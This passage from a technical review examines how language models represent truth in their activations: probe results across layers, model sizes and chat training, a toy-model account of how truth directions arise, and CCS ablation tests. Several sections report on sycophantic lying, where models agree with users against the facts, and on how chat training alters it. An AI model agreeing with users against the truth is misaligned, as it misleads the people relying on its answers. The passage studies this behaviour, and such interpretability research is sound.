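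*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) compares the leading principal components of sycophantic and factual agreement at layer 8. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles, their similarity was 0.153, compared with 0.317 for random splits of the same activations. If the two groups also differed in topic, that alone could lower their similarity. A direction that reduced sycophantic agreement overlapped almost equally with both sets of components, so their low similarity doesn't explain why steering affected one behaviour more than the other.

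Agreement therefore clearly outranks truth in the early layers of some instruction-tuned models, and the two are about equal in the middle layers of one of them. The truth effect in these replies may not be the same as the general truth direction, because probes for factual truth were near chance on the sycophantic lies of Ying and colleagues. Most of the questions that Vennemeyer and colleagues used come from Marks and Tegmark's datasets, so one could test this by fitting a probe to the plain statements and checking whether it separates genuine from sycophantic agreement about the same facts.

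## Comparisons across layers

In the early layers of Llama-3.3-70B, agreement with the user was far more prominent than truth, and correct replies became easy to tell from incorrect ones only in the late layers. The layer also affects how prominent truth is for plain factual statements. Most of the studies described so far used activations from a single layer, so their results might have been different a few layers earlier or later.

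### How researchers choose a layer

Marks and Tegmark chose their layer by activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unlabelled one that placed Chicago in Canada. They also ran the model on the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true. Then they copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one layer and one token position at a time, and recorded how far each copy moved the model's answer towards TRUE.

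The copied activations that affected the model's answer were those over the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt. Activations over the name probably encode which city it is, and those at the end of the prompt encode the answer the model is about to give. Marks and Tegmark therefore looked for truth at the end of the statement. They used layer 15, the deepest layer at which copying the activations over the full stop still had a clear effect.

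Patching shows that an activation affects the answer, but it replaces the whole activation, so it can't show which direction is responsible. The patching prompt also required a true-or-false judgment, whereas the statements that Marks and Tegmark later plotted were presented without other text.

Bürger and colleagues and Bao and colleagues instead chose the layer with the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance:

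R = (|m₁ − m|² + |m₀ − m|²) / (V₁ + V₀)

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average true and false activations, m is the overall average, and V₁ and V₀ are the variances within the two classes. In the toy model, with truth at ±1 and topic at ±3, R is (1 + 1)/(10 + 10), or 0.1. Without the variation in topic, R would be 1, but a labelled probe separates true from false almost perfectly in both cases. R is therefore highest at the layer where truth accounts for the largest share of the raw variance, which may not be the layer where a probe works best.

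The ratio can also mislead when all the statements are affirmative. In the two-direction model, true and false affirmative statements differ along both the general and the polarity-sensitive truth direction, so a layer can score well because of the polarity-sensitive direction alone. Using equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements would avoid this.

Bao and colleagues used the ratio to choose layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B. They found that truth was not prominent in the early-middle layers of Llama-2-7B. Poulis and colleagues computed the ratio for nine tasks in one model and found that it peaked at different layers for different tasks.

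### Nine tasks at every layer

Poulis and colleagues fitted a probe at every layer of two Llama and two Gemma chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Six tasks, F0 to F5, are about the locations of cities, and three, A1 to A3, are about arithmetic. Half the statements in each task are true. Wrong sums are off by at most 10, so the false answers aren't obvious.

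The probes are logistic regressions on the activation at the final full stop. The table gives the percentage of raw variance at layer 25 that lies along each task's truth direction, and along the highest-variance direction at right angles to it.

| Task | Content of the statements | Truth direction | Largest other direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | A city is in a country | 17.0 | 29.3 |
| F1 | A city is not in a country | 13.6 | 8.5 |
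| F2 | Two city statements joined by "and" | 29.3 | 18.5 |
| F3 | How many of two cities are in a country | 3.3 | 11.6 |
| F4 | How many of five cities are in a country | 1.1 | 42.6 |
| F5 | How many of six cities are in each of two countries | 1.1 | 34.8 |
| A1 | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0 | 32.6 |
| A2 | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7 | 36.0 |
| A3 | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5 | 28.2 |

For the three simplest city tasks, truth accounts for 14 to 29 percent of the variance, far more than in arithmetic. On F1 and F2, activations vary more along the truth direction than along any direction perpendicular to it, so PCA would probably find a direction close to truth. However, these datasets are built from templates, and little else varies in them. True and false statements overlap almost completely in F4 but form separate groups in A1, even though truth accounts for a slightly larger share of the variance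 in F4.

On held-out statements from the same task, the probes for F0 to F3 were almost perfect from the early or middle layers onwards. The probes for arithmetic and for the longer lists of cities became accurate only in much later layers. F3 probably belongs with the easy tasks because the model can check two cities one by one without counting.

At layer 12, the model seemed to barely distinguish right from wrong one-step sums, with an AUROC of only about 0.65. At layer 25, a probe fitted to those sums worked on other sums and averaged 0.96 on the three simplest city tasks. Because arithmetic and the locations of cities have so little in common, this is strong evidence for a shared truth direction. A study confined to an earlier layer could easily have missed it.

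Transfer to the harder tasks was poor even at layer 25. A probe fitted to F3 had an AUROC of 0.57 on F4, while a probe fitted to F4 reached 0.82. Poulis and colleagues varied the length of the list to find out what made F4 hard. Performance dropped at three cities and changed little with a fourth and fifth, which suggests that counting was the obstacle. In arithmetic, a probe fitted to two-step calculations scored below 0.65 on three-step ones.

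Poulis and colleagues argue that a lack of ability can't explain the failure on F4, because truth is linearly readable there. But a rough estimate of the count might also produce an AUROC of 0.82. Vicidomini recommends checking that a model can do a task before studying how it represents the results, and Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the model answers these questions correctly. Truth may therefore be hard to find in the harder tasks because the model hasn't worked out the answer by the time it reaches the full stop. Statements also get longer as the tasks get harder, and the added length could itself lower performance.

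### How the truth direction turns with depth

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes fitted to F0 were nearly perfect on F0 from layer 4. But from layer 4 to layer 10 they had an AUROC close to 0 on F1, so they scored almost every false negated statement above the true ones. In the middle layers they began to classify negated statements correctly too.

Poulis and colleagues traced this to the two truth directions. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general one about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive one, whose share was shrinking.

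If we treat these shares as the squared lengths of two perpendicular directions, the angle between the affirmative and negated truth directions is about 126 degrees at layer 7 and 90 degrees at layer 12. A probe trained on affirmative statements should then give reversed answers on negated statements before layer 12 and correct answers after it, which is close to what happened.

The early probes must respond to whether the city and country belong together, before the model has taken the "not" in each F1 statement into account. Poulis and colleagues interpret these probes as capturing sentence polarity, but that can't be quite right. Because every statement in F1 contains "not", a probe that detected only that word would give them all the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5 instead of 0.

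Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B in 2023. In early layers, the direction from false to true for statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles at layer 12 of 40 and lined up in later layers. In the two-direction model, the angle falls from 180 degrees to 90 and then to nearly 0 as the general direction becomes more prominent than the polarity-sensitive one. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the language model first represents something like close association and later makes a more abstract feature more prominent. They also found that true and false statements joined by "and" separated in later layers than simple ones.

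This happens at different layers in different models. In Vicidomini's Qwen model, the polarity-sensitive direction was still the longer one halfway through the network. Poulis and colleagues are therefore right that the plane Bürger and colleagues found describes a stage of processing, but in some models that stage may last well beyond the early layers.

After the turn, the direction became more stable. For F0 to F3, probes from different late layers pointed in similar directions, while those from early layers did not. The probes for arithmetic and longer lists agreed less across late layers, perhaps because the model was still computing the answer there.

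### Asking the model to judge the statement

Poulis and colleagues repeated the tests with the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For the simplest city tasks, the new truth directions were almost at right angles to those for the plain statements. The old and new probes also classified differently, which a low cosine alone doesn't prove. At some layers, the accuracy of the old F0 and F1 probes dropped sharply on the new prompts.

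When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but left out "Answer:", the directions were again close to those for plain statements. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with a meaningless sentence, such as "Green table running bright.", before the statement, the directions moved, but less than with the question. Replacing the colon with a full stop made almost no difference. The large shift therefore seems to require both a request for a judgment and a place where the model is about to give one.

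The question and the cue together also improved transfer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes fitted to one-step sums had an average AUROC of 1.0 on the simplest city tasks, and those fitted to two-step calculations reached 0.96, whereas transfer had been weak with plain statements. Prompts with a meaningless sentence or a neutral instruction didn't have this effect.

The question may make truth more prominent, or the probes may be detecting the model's upcoming answer. A probe that detects "yes" would transfer well between questions about sums and questions about cities, because the word is the same in both. The study didn't examine the model's outputs, so it can't separate these explanations. The effect also differed between model families. In the Gemma models, the question mainly improved transfer from the counting tasks to the simpler city tasks.

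### Why the last layer can be a poor choice

Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default, but their results suggest that it isn't always the best choice. CCS was more accurate with activations from the middle of T5 and UnifiedQA than with those from the end. These models have an encoder that reads the text and a decoder that writes the answer. The prefix of absurd answers didn't reduce CCS's accuracy on UnifiedQA's encoder activations, but it reduced accuracy on the decoder activations from 81.0 to 73.5 percent.

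Fabien Roger tested a different disturbance in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023). Each text in the original experiments ended with the answer, and Roger added a suffix after it, such as "That's right!". He then fitted probes at the last layer and eight layers earlier, using only datasets on which a probe trained with labels at the last layer was at least 90 percent accurate.

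In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, these longer suffixes sometimes made CCS much less accurate at the last layer, although a full stop did no harm. They reduced its accuracy less eight layers earlier. Without a suffix, CCS was about equally accurate at both layers. Suffixes did not affect accuracy in UnifiedQA's encoder, where the last layer gave the best results. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding of Burns and colleagues, because the end of the encoder is the middle of the whole network.

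Roger suggests that GPT-J builds up abstract features and then discards those that don't help predict the next token. An answer's truth may still affect the text right after it, but matters less after "That's right!" An encoder passes its last layer to a decoder, so keeping abstract features in that layer is more useful.

However, logistic regression with labels still did well at GPT-J's last layer with the suffixes, which Roger couldn't explain. If the model had discarded the information about truth, the labelled probe should have failed too. More likely, truth was still present but less prominent, because some other difference between the paired texts had become larger. A method without labels is much more likely to fail in that case.

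A direction's effect on outputs also varies with depth, even across layers where probes perform similarly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that truthfulness probes in LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models performed similarly from three-eighths of the way through the network upwards. Shifting activations along the mean-difference direction had its strongest effect at mid depth and little effect in the upper layers.

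### What attention and feed-forward networks add

Each layer changes an activation by adding two vectors to it. One comes from attention, which brings in information from other token positions, and the other comes from a feed-forward network, which uses only the current position. Because the vectors are added, researchers can measure how much each one moves the activation along a truth axis.

Vicidomini compared layers in 14 small models, using the leading direction of the differences between true and false sentences. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, separation along this direction improved smoothly up to layer 16 of 28 and then got worse. Combining readings from all the layers raised the AUROC by at most 0.02 over the best single layer. Across the 14 models, separation peaked between roughly a third and two-thirds of the way through the network.

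At the peak, the vector that attention added separated true from false better than the feed-forward vector in every model. It also did better than the full activation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUROCs were 0.845 for the attention vector, 0.734 for the feed-forward vector and 0.792 for the full activation.

The feed-forward network's effect seemed to reverse just after the peak. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the axis fitted at the peak, it moved true statements 0.58 standard deviations towards the true end, relative to false ones. One layer later, it moved them 0.82 standard deviations the other way. Thirteen of the 14 models showed this change of sign.

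Vicidomini then found that much of this was an artefact. When he fitted the axis two layers earlier or later, the change of sign moved with it. An activation at the end of a layer already contains what the feed-forward network added there, so an axis fitted at that point tilts towards that addition. When he fitted the axis just before the feed-forward network acted, the network's contribution along it was already negative in the same layer (−0.41 in Qwen2.5-1.5B), while attention's was positive (+1.31).

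This opposition held in most of the models with a clear axis to measure. The larger of two Granite models was an exception. It is a mixture-of-experts model and sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward networks. Vicidomini suggests that the true and false sentences in a pair may pass through different networks, but he didn't test this.

More direct evidence comes from Vicidomini, who switched off the feed-forward networks for three layers after the peak in nine models and refitted the axis at the end of those layers. The AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.17 over those layers in the normal run, and it ended 0.05 to 0.21 higher than that run when the feed-forward networks were off. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, it fell from 0.691 to 0.551 in the normal run but rose to 0.744 without them.

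Movement against the truth axis explains little of this decline. When Vicidomini removed only the part of the feed-forward vector that lay along the axis, the AUROC rose by 0.014 on average. The feed-forward networks may instead enlarge other differences between the two sentences, so that truth is no longer the leading direction. It isn't known whether larger models behave the same way.

### Methods without labels at an arbitrary layer

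A method without labels can find truth at one layer and miss it a few layers away. In Llama-3.2-1B, the leading direction of the pair differences had an AUROC of 0.69 at the peak layer and was close to chance three layers later.

The layer can also determine which truth direction the method finds. Suppose we run PCA on the activation differences between true and false sentences in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using affirmative and negated pairs that differ in a content word. Based on the shares that Poulis and colleagues measured, we would expect the first component to be the polarity-sensitive direction at layer 7 and the general direction at layer 16. The two directions are about equally strong at layer 12, so small differences in the sample could put the first component anywhere between them.

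Pairing each statement with its negation avoids this problem because the polarity-sensitive part cancels. But at layer 7 the general direction is only about half as long as the polarity-sensitive one, so another feature could easily outweigh the general part that remains.

The usual ways of choosing a layer require labels. The variance ratio and held-out AUROC are computed from them, and activation patching needs pairs of statements known to be true and false. For models with an encoder and a decoder, Burns and colleagues chose between the two without labels, using whichever generally gave CCS a lower loss. For UnifiedQA this was the encoder, which later proved robust to the misleading prefix. But a low loss isn't a reliable guide, since Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes had a low loss and were still close to chance.

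A researcher could instead choose the layer using facts that people already know, and then apply the method to questions that nobody can answer. The known facts should include negated statements, because affirmative ones alone would make layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct look nearly perfect. Even then, the chosen layer may be too early for the unanswered questions, which are more likely to need several steps of reasoning than a single remembered fact. Simple facts about cities were easy to read at much earlier layers than the results of calculations were.

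## Comparisons across model size and training

In LLaMA-2-13B, the truth directions for statements about cities and for their negations are opposite in early layers and aligned in later ones. Marks and Tegmark found a similar change across model sizes. Truth may therefore be more prominent in larger models. But larger models also store more facts, and newer models are trained on different text, so size itself may not be the cause.

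### Three sizes of LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark compared models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the 7B model, statements comparing two numbers clustered by surface features. In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, both kinds of statement separated along a shared direction. Probes also transferred better between datasets in the larger models. Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models represent surface features of a text, while larger ones also represent more abstract properties, possibly including truth.

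These plots show only the top two principal components, so they can miss less prominent features. In the 13B model, a probe fitted to both kinds of comparison correctly classified more than 95 percent of Spanish translations. That model therefore had a shared truth direction, even though "larger" and "smaller" separated in opposite directions in the plot. The 13B and 70B models probably differ in how prominent the shared direction is, not in whether it exists.

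A small shift in prominence can also look like a sudden change. Suppose the general truth direction grows from 0.9 to 1.1 times the length of a rival direction that reverses between "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. A mean-difference probe fitted to "larger than" statements then goes from getting every "smaller than" statement wrong to getting them all right, although the angle between the directions that separate true from false in the two sets changes only from 96 to 85 degrees.

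Comparing three sizes of one model family can't show what caused the change. The 70B model has more layers, dimensions and knowledge than the others, and these or any other differences that grow with size could explain the results equally well. Even if size had no effect, the results from three models would line up in order of size by chance one time in six. Testing one family also doesn't show how different training data would affect the results, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their results may not hold for other models.

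The models also differ in where they store information about the whole statement. In the patching experiments, the two smaller models stored it at the full stop. The 70B model did this for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations. Reading activations at the full stop may therefore understate how prominent truth is in the largest model, which makes its better transfer more convincing.

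### Newer models of similar size

Bao and colleagues ran their negation tests on models from different generations, which helps separate the effects of size and training. The table shows the number of topics on which probes fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC above 0.5 on the negated versions.

| Model | Topics out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 4 (marginal on scientific facts) |
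| Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, chat | 6 |

The probes failed on every topic in Llama-2-7B but succeeded on most topics in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. All three models are about the same size, so size alone can't explain the difference. Bao and colleagues attribute it to general capability, as measured by standard benchmarks, and conclude that only capable models have a consistent truth direction. But capability is a mixture of knowledge, language understanding and other skills, so this describes the pattern more than it explains it.

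A low count can also mean that the polarity-sensitive truth direction is the longer of the two at the chosen layer. The count for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B comes from layer 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two truth directions about equally strong. A count taken a few layers later might have been higher.

Vicidomini compared 14 models with between half a billion and 3 billion parameters. The table shows CounterFact results for eight of them. "Known facts" is the share of sampled prompts that the model completed correctly.

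| Model | Known facts | AUROC, leading direction | AUROC, full probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% | 0.705 | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 32% | 0.790 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38% | 0.831 | 0.882 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 0.690 | 0.831 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 33% | 0.616 | 0.644 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 38% | 0.694 | 0.759 |

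Within the ordinary Qwen and Llama models, truth separates better as size increases, but the share of known facts also rises. The coding model helps distinguish the effect of size from that of knowledge. It is twice the size of Qwen2.5-1.5B but has the same share of known facts, and truth separates about equally well in both. This suggests that knowledge matters more than size, but it is a single comparison, and the AUROC difference between the coding model and the ordinary 3B model is less than twice the sampling error of one AUROC.

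Knowledge doesn't explain the differences between model families. Phi-2 has as high a share of known facts as Qwen2.5-3B and is nearly as large, yet its full probe does no better than the smallest Qwen model's. Across all 14 models, the full probe's AUROC correlates at about 0.5 with model size and 0.4 with the share of known facts. With so few models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

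### Why predicting text might reward tracking truth

These comparisons don't explain why a model that only learns to predict text should represent truth at all. To explain this, Ravfogel and colleagues propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also claim that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second.

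The idea is close to an earlier proposal that language models learn to imitate different kinds of author, some truthful and some not. That proposal relied on truthful and untruthful authors using different vocabulary, which the new hypothesis does not require because the model can check a claim against facts it has memorised.

The direct evidence that falsehoods cluster is weaker than it looks. It comes from mentions of events in news articles, labelled according to FactBank, an annotation scheme in which "certainly false" means that the text presents the event as not having happened. The collapse in "The bridge did not collapse" is labelled "certainly false" even when the sentence is true. The articles therefore show that denials cluster, which doesn't imply that false claims do.

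In the toy setting, where the two attributes in a sequence are either both correct or both random, we can work out why tracking truth helps. Suppose 99 percent of sequences are correct and there are 512 possible attributes. A model that has memorised the facts but doesn't use whether the first attribute was correct should always give the correct second attribute a probability of about 99 percent. Each wrong attribute then gets only 0.01/512, so the model's loss on the second attribute of a random sequence is about 15.6 bits.

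A model that uses the first attribute to detect random sequences can spread its prediction for the second attribute evenly over all 512 possibilities in those sequences, for a loss of 9 bits. This reduces the loss by 6.6 bits on the 1 percent of sequences that are random, and by a little on the others, where the model can now be certain. Tracking truth therefore nearly halves the average loss on the second attribute, from 0.17 to 0.09 bits, even though false sequences are rare.

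### How memorised facts can produce a truth direction

Ravfogel and colleagues first analysed a one-layer transformer that gives each subject and each attribute its own axis. The layer memorises a fact by learning to add the correct attribute when the subject appears. Later in training, it also learns to subtract each token's own direction. In the end, "France" contributes +Paris and −France to the activation, while "Paris" contributes +France and −Paris.

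In the pair "France, Paris", "France" contributes +Paris and −France, and "Paris" contributes +France and −Paris, so the four terms cancel. In "France, Rome", "Rome" instead contributes +Italy and −Rome, which leaves +Paris, −France, +Italy and −Rome. The activation vector is therefore longer after a false pair than after a true one.

A difference in length is not yet a truth direction, because the leftover terms lie on different axes for different facts. No linear probe could separate true from false pairs at this stage. For example, the true pairs France–Paris and Italy–Rome contain the same four words as the false pairs France–Rome and Italy–Paris, and each word contributes the same vector wherever it appears. Any linear score therefore has the same total over the two true pairs as over the two false ones, so it can't put both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

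Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each activation to a fixed length, solves this problem. Suppose each contribution above has size 1. In a true pair, the activation at the attribute has a squared length of 2, with 1 from the attribute itself and 1 from a component that marks its position in the sequence. In a false pair, there are also four leftover terms, each halved because the layer averages over two tokens. Together they add 1 to the squared length, for a total of 3. Dividing by the length shrinks the position component to 0.71 in true pairs and 0.58 in false ones, so a threshold on that component separates them.

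The same rescaling makes the model's next prediction more confident after a true pair, because it also divides the predicted attribute by a smaller length. The model needs to adjust its confidence to lower its loss.

### Memorisation first, separation later

Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the parameters of a one-layer model on data in which 99 percent of the sequences were true. The model first memorised the facts, and then predicted the memorised attribute with near certainty even in random sequences. Linear separation appeared much later and abruptly, after roughly a million sequences, of which about 10,000 were random. At about the same time, the model's confidence in the memorised attribute fell on random sequences.

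It makes sense that memorisation comes before the separation of true from false sequences, because the model can't check an attribute against a fact it hasn't memorised. A larger share of true sequences delayed the separation. It still appeared when 99.9 percent of the sequences were true, but not when all of them were, because the model then learned not to attend to the first pair. When the researchers fixed the attention so that the model couldn't ignore that pair, a truth direction appeared even without any false sequences. A truth direction can therefore arise as a by-product of memorising facts, without any reward for detecting falsehoods.

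They found the same order when they trained small transformers with two to nine layers on CounterFact sentences, joined in pairs that were either both true or both false. These models also had feed-forward networks, as ordinary language models do.

The toy results show that training on next-token prediction is enough to produce a truth direction, even when true and false text don't differ in style. They don't show that large models acquire their truth directions this way, and Ravfogel and colleagues say other mechanisms are likely. The toy models also don't explain why truth directions transfer between topics, their best-known property, because the first toy corpus and each CounterFact model's training data contained only one kind of fact, such as where people work in the CounterFact case.

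### Checks on pretrained models

If false statements cluster in training text, a false context should make a model less likely to give a correct answer. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-3-8B with sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.5 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. Shifting the activations towards the true side tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences.

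This fits the hypothesis but isn't strong evidence for it. The false sentences pair people with the wrong languages, and the model may simply continue that pattern. A better test would use false sentences about an unrelated subject, so that they shared only falsehood with the final sentence.

The same researchers examined checkpoints saved throughout the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, to see whether memorisation also comes first in a large model. Each input contained four factual statements. The first three served as context and were either all true or all false. "Memorised" is the share of final statements that the model completed correctly. The probe classified the context as true or false. The two right-hand columns show each measure as a share of its final value, counting only the part of the AUROC above 0.5.

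| Training step | Memorised | AUROC of the probe | Share of final memorisation | Share of final AUROC gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.587 | 28% | 26% |
| 5,000 | 44% | 0.648 | 50% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.667 | 63% | 50% |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.754 | 75% | 77% |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.759 | 83% | 78% |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.799 | 94% | 90% |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.831 | 100% | 100% |

Ravfogel and colleagues see a resemblance to the toy model's two phases here, although they note that separation begins to improve before memorisation levels off. Even this qualified comparison seems too strong, because the two measures in the right-hand columns rise almost together. The AUROC is also noisy. It was 0.38 before training, when it should have been about 0.5, and it dipped from 0.835 to 0.783 near the end before recovering.

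New facts keep appearing in a real model's training data, which could make the phases hard to tell apart. Each fact might still go through memorisation and then separation at its own time. To test this, one could group facts by when the model first completes them correctly and track the probe's performance on each group.

The proposed mechanism did not carry over to Pythia, where the separation grew gradually over many layers and layer normalisation did not appear to create it. The incentive to track truth may still be the same, even if large models respond to it differently.

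### Before and after chat training

Comparing a model before and after chat training is cleaner than comparing models of different sizes, because the model's size and most of its training data stay the same. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, chat training moved the representation of sycophantic lying away from that of factual truth. Probes for factual truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. Chat training removed at least half of the probes' advantage over chance.

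Probes trained on sycophantic lying also transferred worse to factual truth in the chat models than in the base models, and the probes' directions were less similar. Results were similar for a smaller Llama model and for Qwen2.5 models. Even in the base models, factual probes detected sycophantic lies poorly.

Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. Learning to give in to users might instead cause a model to represent sycophantic replies differently. Post-training also combines several kinds of training, and the comparison doesn't show which moved the directions. Measuring the directions and the rate of sycophantic answers at several points during post-training would help show which changes first.

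For plain factual statements, post-training seems to preserve or increase the prominence of truth. In Bao and colleagues' counts, chat versions did at least as well as the base models. In Vicidomini's 14-model comparison, the leading direction's AUROC rose from 0.777 in the base version of Gemma-2-2B to 0.876 in the chat version, while the full probe's rose only from 0.875 to 0.883. Gemma's chat training therefore added little information about truth that a linear probe could read, but it made truth a much larger part of the difference between true and false sentences. In Qwen2.5-3B, the leading direction improved by only 0.013, which is within the sampling error, so the large change may be specific to Gemma.

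### Frontier models

None of these comparisons includes a current frontier model. The largest models compared have 70 billion parameters, and the newest are from the Llama 3 family, which Meta released in 2024. Bao and colleagues note that their hypothesis about capable models remains untested even on GPT-4, released in 2023. Outside researchers can't read the activations of models whose weights are private, so the developers would have to run such tests or give others access.

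If the trend in the open models continues, frontier models should have a strong general truth direction for simple facts. But 70-billion-parameter models already separate true from false statements of such facts almost perfectly, so AUROC can't show much further improvement. Variance shares and tests without labels would be better measures of prominence. Frontier models' representation of sycophantic lies is harder to predict, because post-training weakened the link between sycophantic lying and factual truth in every model family that Ying and colleagues tested, and frontier models may go through much more post-training.

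## Ablation and intervention experiments

Most of the results so far concern what a probe can read from activations. They don't show whether a direction found without labels is special, or whether the model uses it when it answers. To test this, researchers either remove the part of each activation that lies along a direction (ablation) or add a multiple of the direction to the activation (steering).

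### Probes with random directions

Fabien Roger, whose suffix tests showed how fragile CCS is at GPT-J's last layer, also compared CCS with untrained probes made from the random directions where CCS starts training. These probes averaged 75 percent accuracy on some of the easier datasets. Like Burns and colleagues, he used the test labels to choose each probe's sign, but doing so raises the accuracy of random guessing only slightly above 50 percent.

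The 75 percent is itself a rough measure of prominence. CCS picks an answer according to whether the pair difference scores above or below zero, and a random direction picks up a little of everything that varies between the two texts. Let s be the share of the variance in the pair differences that comes from which answer is right. If the rest is bell-shaped noise spread over many directions, random probes have an average accuracy of

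1/2 + arctan(√(s/(1 − s)))/π

If the right answer accounts for 1 percent of the variance in the pair differences, the accuracy is 53 percent. A share of 10 percent gives 60 percent, and a share of 50 percent gives 75 percent. On this estimate, the right answer accounted for about half the variance on those easy datasets. That share would be smaller if the remaining variance lay in only a few directions.

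Burns also took the result as some evidence that accurate directions can be salient. He doubted that the result would hold for most models and datasets, since UnifiedQA was trained to answer questions and reviews are among the easiest tasks. On reviews, the feature could also be sentiment. He added that raising accuracy from 75 to 95 percent cuts the errors to a fifth, so CCS still did much better than random directions.

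Other tests by Roger suggest that the direction CCS finds isn't arbitrary. A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as separate probes for each. On datasets where CCS was accurate, training from different random starting points led to similar directions.

### Twenty probes at right angles

Roger then fitted CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. After 20 rounds, average accuracy had fallen only slightly. On UnifiedQA with all datasets combined, the first probe got 92 percent right and the second got 91 percent.

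Weighted sums of these probes often worked too. Roger concluded that singling out the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits of information, one for each direction that could be included or left out. Burns had hoped that one to three bits would be enough.

Burns replied that many different planes can separate two clusters that lie far apart in a high-dimensional space. If 20 probes sort the statements into nearly the same two groups, they are equivalent for his purposes, no matter how much their directions differ. He wanted to know whether their predictions differed meaningfully, which the accuracies don't show.

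The probes were also less consistent than their accuracy suggests. On held-out questions, the CCS loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss a probe could get by giving every text a probability of 0.4. Many probes classified both answers to a question as true, or both as false, but still gave the right answer a higher probability.

Roger's ablation test seems to contradict the result from the 20 probes. He subtracted the average false activation from the average true one and removed this mean-difference direction from all the activations. The accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes then fell to about 50 percent. If 20 directions at right angles each carry enough information to classify the texts, it seems odd that removing one direction should stop all the probes from working.

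### Why both results can hold

Suppose truth shifts each of 20 coordinates by +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and each coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A probe that uses one coordinate makes a mistake only when the noise exceeds two standard deviations in the wrong direction, so it classifies about 98 percent of statements correctly. There are 20 such probes, one for each coordinate, and they are all at right angles to one another.

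The average true statement lies at (1, 1, …, 1) and the average false one at (−1, −1, …, −1), so the mean-difference direction weights all 20 coordinates equally. Removing it subtracts the average of a statement's 20 coordinates from each of them. This average is about 1 for a true statement and about −1 for a false one, so every coordinate ends up near 0. Only noise remains, so every linear probe fails to tell true statements from false ones.

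The table shows how well a probe could still perform after each kind of removal. The middle column gives the distance from each class average to the midpoint between the two, in standard deviations of the noise.

| Direction removed | Remaining distance | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | almost exactly 100% |
| One coordinate | 8.7 | almost exactly 100% |
| A direction 26 degrees from the mean difference | 3.9 | 99.995% |
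| The mean difference | 0 | 50% |

Even when a probe's direction is within 26 degrees of the difference between the class averages, removing it leaves enough of that difference to fit another nearly perfect probe. Finding 20 good probes in a row therefore mainly shows that each fit missed part of the difference.

Twenty accurate probes at right angles don't show that the model has 20 truth features. Because the noise is equally strong in every direction, we can rotate the axes so that one of them runs along the mean difference. Truth then shifts that coordinate by about 4.5 and doesn't change the other 19. The same activations can therefore be described as one large feature instead of 20 small ones. The number of accurate probes at right angles depends on how far apart the classes are. If they were half as far apart, only five such probes could have 98 percent accuracy.

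The example also supports Burns's reply. Any two of the single-coordinate probes agree on about 96 percent of statements, and sums of ten coordinates agree on practically all of them, so Roger's 20 bits would mostly serve to choose between probes that give the same answers. This holds only while the coordinates vary together. If some of them tracked popular belief, the probes would still agree about Paris but would disagree about goldfish, where popular belief is wrong.

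The ablation result is largely a fact about linear algebra, so Burns went too far in reading it as a sign that there is functionally just one truth feature. One reader generated synthetic data in which two independent coordinates each predicted the label, removed the difference between the class means, and found that no linear classifier did well. *LEACE* (2023) proves more generally that if the classes have equal averages, no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the prediction, such as the one used in logistic regression.

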